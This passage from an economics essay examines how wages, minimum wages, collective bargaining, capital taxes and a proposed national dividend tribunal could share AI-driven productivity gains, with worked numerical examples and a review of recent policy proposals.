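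Greenwell reports that the share of employees under federally registered collective agreements rose from 15.6 per cent just before the Act to 22.5 per cent in mid-2025. That total includes ordinary agreements at single firms, many of them renewals, so only part of the increase can be due to multi-employer bargaining. Unemployment was also low, which helps unions under any law. Labour's share of income outside mining would better measure the Act's effect, but it will take most of a business cycle to judge how that share has changed.

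## Which mechanisms could work if labour's share falls sharply

Australia's new bargaining rules, like its old awards, can raise pay only for people who have an employer. The table compares the earlier mechanisms in the example economy after AI has doubled output and left total wages at 6,000. The fourth column shows what each of the 100 workers would receive on top of their wage of 60 in the lagging-pay case. The last column shows what each of the 50 people without work would receive in the lost-jobs case.

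| Mechanism | Draws on | Pays | Lagging-pay case, extra per worker | Lost-jobs case, per person without work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wage indexed to prices | Wages | The employed | 0 | 0 |
| Prices-plus-productivity rule in every industry | Wages | The employed | 60 | 0 |
| Four-day week with pay of 96 | Hours and wages | The employed | 36 and a day off | 0, unless firms hire to cover lost hours |
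| Severance pay of 16 weeks | Wages, once | The dismissed | 0 | 18.50, once |
| Child endowment from a 2.5% payroll tax | Wages | Families with children | 1.50 | Up to 3 |
| Bonus of a tenth of profit | Firm profits | The firm's employees | 14 | 0 |
| Retirement funds owning a fifth of capital | Capital income | Account holders | 28 | 28, usually after age 60 |
| New shares worth 20% of profits each year | Firm profits | Members of the funds | 2.80 after one year, 28 after 11 | The same, if still members |

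The prices-plus-productivity rule returns the most money, and all of it goes to people with jobs. It works only if firms keep employing them at twice the old wage.

### Does a higher wage speed up automation?

Suppose a firm needs 140 jobs done. Each job brings in 200 a year, and AI can do any of them for 110. The firm can attract 100 people at a wage of 60, but for each further person it has to raise everybody's pay by 0.50. Hiring one more person would cost 110.50, made up of 60.50 for that person and 50 in raises for the others, which is slightly more than AI costs. The firm stops at 100 people and gives the other 40 jobs to AI. A tribunal then sets a minimum wage.

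| Minimum wage | People hired | Jobs done by AI | Total wages | Firm's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (firm pays 60) | 100 | 40 | 6,000 | 17,600 |
| 80 | 140 | 0 | 11,200 | 16,800 |
| 100 | 140 | 0 | 14,000 | 14,000 |
| 120 | 0 | 140 | 0 | 12,600 |

Up to 110, a higher minimum wage raises pay and slows automation. The firm had been limiting hiring to keep everyone's wage low, but once it must pay 80 anyway, hiring fewer people no longer lowers the wage. Economists call this power over wages monopsony, and it arises when workers have few other employers nearby or find it costly to move.

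If many firms instead compete for the same workers, competition pushes pay up to 110 without a tribunal. A firm that paid 60 would lose its staff to rivals, since each worker saves a rival the 110 that AI would cost. A minimum below 110 has no effect, and a minimum above it leads firms to replace every worker with AI.

The firm in the table also earns a monopoly profit, because competitors have not pushed down the 200 it charges for each job's output. It could pay 140 people 120 each and still make 11,200, but it makes 1,400 more by using AI, so it replaces them. Higgins's rule that a firm must pay a fair wage whatever its profits works less well when the firm can buy a substitute for the worker. At a minimum wage of 110, the highest that keeps people employed, the firm still makes a profit of 12,600 that no minimum wage can transfer to workers.

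The AI supplier can shrink the safe range further by cutting its price. Suppose one company sells the AI, and supplying it costs 70 per job. With no minimum wage, its most profitable price is 110. If the tribunal sets a minimum of 80, the supplier would sell nothing at 110, but it can win all 140 jobs by charging just under 80, for a profit of nearly 1,400. A tribunal that looked only at the market price of AI would think 80 was safe. It would also need to know what AI costs to supply, and that cost may fall between hearings.

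Doruk Cengiz and colleagues studied 138 increases in American state minimum wages between 1979 and 2016 and found that the number of low-paid jobs hardly changed over the following five years. Grace Lordan and David Neumark found in 2018 that higher minimum wages reduced the share of low-skilled workers in jobs that machines could do. Moderate minimum wage increases therefore seem fairly safe for employment overall, with some losses where automation is easy, but neither study covers a time when machines could do most jobs.

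### Workers whom AI replaces and workers it needs

Jackson and Kanik (2026), in *The Economic Benefits and Costs of AI*, model an economy in which people build the AI that competes with other people. They divide workers into three groups:

- Replaceable workers, such as customer service staff and routine coders, do tasks that AI can also do.
- Complementary workers, such as machine learning engineers, build AI, and other firms also want to hire them.
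- Other workers, such as nurses and managers, neither build AI nor compete with it.

As AI improves, the pay of the third group rises in line with GDP. The other two groups' wages move apart for a simple reason. Firms can use either AI or a replaceable worker for the same task, so the worker's wage $w_S$ must equal the price of AI. If only complementary workers build AI, and each can build $A$ units of it, its price is their wage divided by $A$. It follows that

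$$w_S = \frac{w_C}{A} \quad\text{and so}\quad \frac{w_C}{w_S} = A$$

The wage gap between engineers and replaceable workers depends only on how productive AI is, so retraining some replaceable workers as engineers helps them but does not narrow the gap.

The figures below use the simplest settings in Jackson and Kanik's charts, with equal numbers in the first two groups and nobody in the third. The starting wage is 60, to match the worked economy.

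| Productivity of AI | 1 | 4 | 9 | 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wage of a replaceable worker | 60 | 30 | 20 | 15 |
| Wage of a complementary worker | 60 | 120 | 180 | 240 |
| Tax on complementary workers that keeps the others at 60 | 0% | 25% | 22% | 19% |
| Tax on complementary workers that gives everyone the same income | 0% | 37.5% | 44% | 47% |

The tax needed to protect the old wage rises at first and then falls, because the taxed wage eventually grows faster than the shortfall. Sharing the gain equally requires a tax that keeps rising. A government that promised only to protect past living standards could therefore cut the tax just as inequality peaked.

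A minimum wage does much worse than the 25 per cent tax in this example. Suppose a tribunal sets it at 60 when AI's productivity is 4 and its price is 30. Firms replace all the replaceable workers, who then earn nothing. Complementary workers still earn 120, so the combined income of one worker from each group falls from 150 to 120. Under the tax, the replaceable worker would have had 60 and the complementary worker 90.

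If one company controls AI, it charges more and sells less than competing companies would. This slows the replacement of workers and keeps replaceable workers' pay higher, but it lowers total output. Jackson and Kanik find that a tax on the monopolist's profit cannot compensate replaceable workers at first, because the early profit is too small. In their simulation, the tax becomes sufficient only when AI is about 5.9 times as productive as when firms first adopted it. Until then, the government would also have to tax workers whose labour complements AI. A profit tax below 100 per cent does not change how much AI the monopolist sells, because the amount that maximises its profit before tax also maximises its profit after tax.

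Two assumptions make the model's results too optimistic. Everyone works at whatever wage is on offer, so nobody is unemployed and taxes on wages do no harm. The competitive version also has no owners of capital, so workers as a group receive all the income and labour's share cannot fall. To address this second problem, Jackson and Kanik say the same reasoning applies to the owners of the chips, energy, land and data that AI needs, so their income should be taxed as well. That would mostly mean taxing capital.

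### Proposals for stronger bargaining

Tholen and Westwood (2026) argue in *Can the fourth industrial revolution solve the productivity problem?* that institutions and policy, not technology, determine who gains from higher productivity. The American economist Dean Baker draws the same lesson from history in *Dealing With the AI Productivity Boom* (2026). American productivity grew by about 3 per cent a year from 1947 to 1973, when roughly a third of private-sector workers belonged to unions, and most people's pay rose quickly. Just over 6 per cent belong now. Baker blames the decline in membership on laws that made it harder for unions to organise, and points out that Canada, which has a similar culture and economy, has seen no comparable decline.

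Baker's main remedy is compulsory arbitration of a new union's first contract. In the United States, employers can stall until the union gives up on getting one. In Canada, an arbitrator can impose one, which also gives employers a reason to negotiate seriously. Baker would add a shorter working week and a minimum wage that rises with productivity, as the American minimum wage did from its introduction in 1938 until 1968. If that had continued, the federal minimum would now be close to $28 an hour instead of $7.25.

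The first-contract rule would help in the lagging-pay case, particularly where employers have power over wages. It would do little where AI is cheaper than the worker, since a contract does not oblige a firm to keep its staff. The proposed minimum wage is riskier. At $28 it would be higher than the median American wage and well outside the range that Cengiz and colleagues studied. Baker doubts that AI will cause a productivity boom, and the case for copying the post-war decades is much stronger if he is right. Firms in those decades needed more workers to produce more, so his history is weaker evidence about a boom in which they need fewer.

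*Strike while AI is hot*, a paper by the British think tank IPPR, also calls for stronger bargaining rights, and proposes a levy to fund a digital account for each worker. Workers could spend the money on union membership, training or legal help. Because the money would follow them between jobs, it could reach those without a workplace union.

In Australia, Dyrenfurth and colleagues want to add an AI panel to the Fair Work Commission, the existing wage tribunal. They argue that software which allocates shifts, monitors staff or recommends dismissals is doing a manager's work, so the tribunal that already judges managers' decisions should judge the software's too. The panel's technical, legal and industrial experts would help the Commission write standards, review awards and settle disputes. The panel would also help unions that know less about an employer's systems than the employer does.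 Before introducing a high-impact system, employers would have to negotiate an agreement with staff on its purpose, its data and the right to human review, but staff could not veto the system.

The panel would give workers a better chance of contesting a bad system, but it would not redistribute income, since neither standards nor consultation gives workers a claim on profits. Its expertise would still help a tribunal judge how much of an industry's extra output came from AI, or what AI cost to supply.

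### Proposals to tax capital or share its ownership

Growiec and colleagues expect almost all income to go to the owners of physical capital, such as chips and robots, if AI can do every essential task. They compare two ways of sharing that income. Universal basic income is a regular, unconditional payment to everyone, which a tax on capital could fund. Universal basic capital gives everyone a share in the capital itself.

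In the worked economy after AI, a 50 per cent tax on the owners' income of 14,000 would fund a basic income of 70 for each of the 100 people. Giving everyone an equal share of half the capital, or basic capital, would also pay each person 70. Basic capital grows with the economy automatically, whereas a basic income needs an indexation rule, and owners have a reason to lobby for a weak one. Owners also have more reason to hide income from a tax than from a co-owner. For these reasons Growiec and colleagues prefer basic capital, provided that people cannot sell or accumulate their holdings, since ownership would otherwise gradually become concentrated again.

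They are much less hopeful about taxing AI use. A token tax charges for the units of text that AI models process. It could reduce inequality at first, because few people own AI companies. But they expect software to become abundant and its share of income to shrink towards zero, leaving little to tax. This forecast assumes that prices roughly follow what each input adds to output. If a few AI companies kept their prices high, the tax would raise money for longer. The companies could also charge little for tokens and profit from something else they sell with them.

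Consumption taxes discourage investment less than capital taxes do, and Growiec and colleagues cite other research that gives consumption taxes a leading role during the transition. But they take a larger proportion of poor people's income and would miss output that AI systems consumed themselves. Under another proposal, governments would sell permits to build robots and computing capacity and distribute the revenue to citizens. Owners would find this charge harder to avoid because they would have to pay it before building.

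The AI companies have published their own lists. Anthropic (2026), the maker of Claude, ties its proposals to the American unemployment rate:

| Unemployment | Main measures |
|---|---|
| About 5% | Investment accounts for everyone, wage insurance, training grants |
| About 10% | Longer unemployment benefits, payments to those who have used them up, rules to slow job losses |
| Above historical peaks | Long-term income support and new taxes |

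For the last of these cases, the company lists higher capital gains taxes, consumption taxes, and levies on tokens, computing power or AI revenue, but says it is not ready to advocate any of them. It would start the investment accounts now, because they need time to grow, and would let people withdraw money for retraining. The existing American accounts can hold only index funds, and Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* proposes allowing stakes in AI companies. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, went a little further in June, saying that a basic income, funded by a tax on "relevant companies" or on capital gains, could become necessary, according to Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic CEO Floats Tax on AI Firms to Fund Universal Income* (2026).

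Unemployment is a poor trigger in the lagging-pay case, because everybody keeps their job while labour's share halves. Anthropic recognises this and asks governments to watch wages and labour's share as well, but its tiers are based on the unemployment rate.

OpenAI's *20 Ideas for AI-Era Industrial Policy* includes a public wealth fund that would give every citizen a stake in growth, and a shift in taxation towards capital. Jackson and Kanik quote the company's examples of higher taxes on top capital gains, corporate income and sustained returns from AI. OpenAI also wants employers to turn productivity gains into better pay, better benefits or shorter hours, which it calls efficiency dividends. These would require either employers' agreement or a law, and would not reach people without a job. The Decoder reported OpenAI's warning that the gains could concentrate in a few firms "like OpenAI".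 OpenAI would pay some of the taxes it discusses, which gives its support some weight, but a list of options commits it to very little.

US Senator Bernie Sanders introduced a bill in June 2026 for a one-time 50 per cent tax on the largest AI firms, which they would pay in stock to a new sovereign wealth fund (PYMNTS, *Senate Bill Would Require AI Firms to Yield Half Ownership to Public*, 2026). The academics who proposed the idea explain in LPE Project's *What a Tax on AI Can Teach the Left* that they wanted to give the public a voice as an owner as well as revenue. The tax resembles Meidner's plan, except that it would transfer the stock all at once and only from AI companies. If those companies earned 5,000 of the 14,000 in the worked economy, the fund's half would pay each person 25 a year.

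A second bill would tax tokens and spend the money on housing construction, infrastructure, child care and elder care as automation spreads, according to *A new bill would tax AI tokens to fund jobs* (Osmonbekov, 2026). This would create paid work, which a dividend does not. *34 Ways to Tax AI* (Ramzanali, 2026) lists many alternatives, from taxes on data centres' electricity to a windfall profits tax. So governments have plenty of taxes to choose from, but they lack a settled way of deciding how much to take each year and how to share it.

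### A tribunal that sets a national dividend

Wage tribunals used to make that kind of decision in public, after hearing evidence from both sides. No country has a tribunal that sets a dividend from capital income, but a workable design could draw mostly on earlier mechanisms.

Australia's arbitration power covers only industrial disputes between employers and workers, so it cannot support payments to people who have no employer. Parliament would have to use its tax power instead. Laws that impose a tax may deal only with tax, so Parliament would need one Act to impose the levy and another to run the tribunal. The superannuation charge also has separate Acts. The levy Act could set a maximum rate and let the tribunal choose a rate below it, which either house could veto. Ministers already set the rates of some farm levies by regulation, up to a maximum in an Act, but a rate chosen by an independent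 tribunal might be challenged in court.

In Australia, paying the money out may be harder than collecting it. The constitution lists the benefits the federal government may pay, which include child endowment and unemployment benefits but not a dividend for everyone. In 2009 the High Court upheld one-off payments to taxpayers by four votes to three, largely because the government was responding to a financial crisis. A permanent dividend might have to take the form of a refundable tax credit, or of higher pensions, family payments and unemployment benefits. New Zealand's parliament has no such limits and could set up the whole scheme in an ordinary Act.

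**The formula.** The tribunal could aim to keep wages and the dividend together at labour's old share of income. Let $\lambda_0$ be labour's share before AI, $Y$ national income, $W$ total wages and $N$ the number of adults. The dividend for each adult is

$$D = \phi\,\frac{\lambda_0 Y - W}{N}$$

where $\phi$, between 0 and 1, is the part of the gap that the tribunal decides to close. In the worked economy, 60 per cent of 20,000 is 12,000. Wages are 6,000, so the gap is 6,000, or 60 for each person if the tribunal closes all of it.

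| | Lagging-pay case | Lost-jobs case |
|---|---|---|
| Wage of each person with a job | 60 | 120 |
| Dividend | 60 | 60 |
| Income of a person with a job | 120 | 180 |
| Income of a person without a job | – | 60 |
| Income of owners after the levy | 8,000 | 8,000 |

The owners end up with the same 8,000 as under the prices-plus-productivity rule. But in the lost-jobs case, the people without work now receive their old wage of 60. The dividend also doesn't make anyone more expensive to employ. Some people might choose to work less, though Growiec and colleagues report that basic income experiments have generally found this effect to be small.

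**The hearing.** Each year would follow the same steps:

1. The national statistician publishes total wages and national income, averaged over several years.
2. Unions, employers, the government and groups representing people without work argue about how much of the gap to close. The law would have to fund that last group, because the old tribunals heard only organised workers and employers.
3. The tribunal chooses $\phi$ and publishes its reasons.
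4. The tax office collects the levy and pays the dividend.

Averaging matters because Australia's labour share moves with commodity prices. One percentage point of national income is roughly $1,200 a year for each Australian adult. Without averaging, the six-point fall in labour's share between 2015-16 and 2021-22, mostly due to mining, would have added about $7,000 to each adult's annual dividend. Some payment would have been justified, since workers outside mining could not bargain for a share of those profits, but households could not plan around swings of that size. The choice of base year would be as contentious as it was in 1961, so parliament should set it in the Act.

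A formula could run without hearings, as quarterly indexation did until 1953, but it could not respond to a slump, whereas a tribunal can lower $\phi$ and explain why. The tribunal could also set minimum wages, and so use each instrument where it works. For the firm in the first example, it could set a minimum wage of 80 or 100 while AI cost 110, and recover the rest through the dividend. As AI became cheaper, it could hold the minimum wage steady and raise the dividend.

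The levy could fall on company profits above a normal return. The Indian and French bonus formulas both exempt a normal return in the same way, which limits the harm to investment. If a company makes a profit of 14,000, its owners have invested 40,000 and a normal return is 5 per cent, the first 2,000 of profit is exempt. A levy of 50 per cent on the remaining 12,000 raises 6,000.

This works best if AI produces large monopoly profits. If markets are competitive, much of capital's income could instead be a normal return on a very large stock of machines. If the owners had invested 200,000, the exempt return would be 10,000, leaving only 4,000 to tax. Even a 100 per cent levy on that amount would not fund the full dividend. The government would then have to tax the normal return as well, which would reduce investment somewhat, or acquire part of the capital.

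Tax officers would assess the levy and penalise companies that underpaid, as they do under the Superannuation Guarantee, so the tribunal would not need inspectors. The Act should also make the dividend a debt that the government owes to each adult, so that anyone left unpaid could sue for it, as workers could sue for an unpaid award wage.

### Testing the dividend

If a foreign supplier again charges Australian firms 5,000 a year for AI, national income is 15,000 and labour's old share of it is 9,000. Subtracting wages of 6,000 leaves a dividend of 30 per person instead of 60. A charge of 20 per cent on the supplier's Australian sales could add 1,000, or 10 per person. INET Oxford's *Token taxes as a mechanism for reducing AI-driven power concentration* describes a similar surcharge at the point of sale, which would apply even to a supplier with no local office or profit. But if the supplier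 adds the charge to its bills, Australian firms pay it and the country gains nothing. The United States has also threatened tariffs against countries that tax its technology companies' sales. A public fund could avoid both problems by buying the supplier's shares, though it would have to pay the market price for them.

Domestic owners could respond by moving profits abroad. If companies reported half of the taxable 12,000 in a low-tax country, the levy would raise 3,000 and the dividend would again be 30. Growiec and colleagues regard international cooperation as the main remedy. As a fallback, they cite a proposal to base each company's contribution on its sales in the country, since a company can move its headquarters more easily than its customers. Taxes on land and electricity are also hard to avoid because data centres need both, but natural resources earn less than 5 per cent of income.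 A company could also still serve Australian customers from a data centre overseas.

Award systems came under strain when the strongest unions could win more by leaving. No union could opt out of a levy on profits, although a strong union could still bargain for higher wages, keep the whole increase, and bear only a small part of the resulting cut in the dividend. The levy would depend instead on companies reporting their profits accurately, which is also the weak point of profit-sharing formulas. The tribunal could at least compare the levy collected with profits in the national accounts each year and publish the gap.

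Political reversal is probably the greatest danger. New governments abolished both New Zealand's Fair Pay Agreements and Sweden's wage-earner funds. A dividend that reached every voter would be harder to abolish, but a government could still reduce it easily. Alaska has paid its residents an annual dividend from an oil fund since 1982. The state's constitution protects the fund's capital but not the payment, and in 2016 the governor cut that year's dividend by about half, to $1,022.

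Australia could protect part of the money by putting it into personal accounts, as it did with superannuation. Suppose the tribunal in the worked economy paid out half of the 6,000 and invested the rest. Each person would get 30 a year in cash instead of 60. The 3,000 invested each year would buy about 2 per cent of all capital, even if the levy did not lower share prices, so the accounts would hold a fifth of all capital within ten years. They would then earn 28 a year for each person, and that income would continue if a later government repealed the levy.
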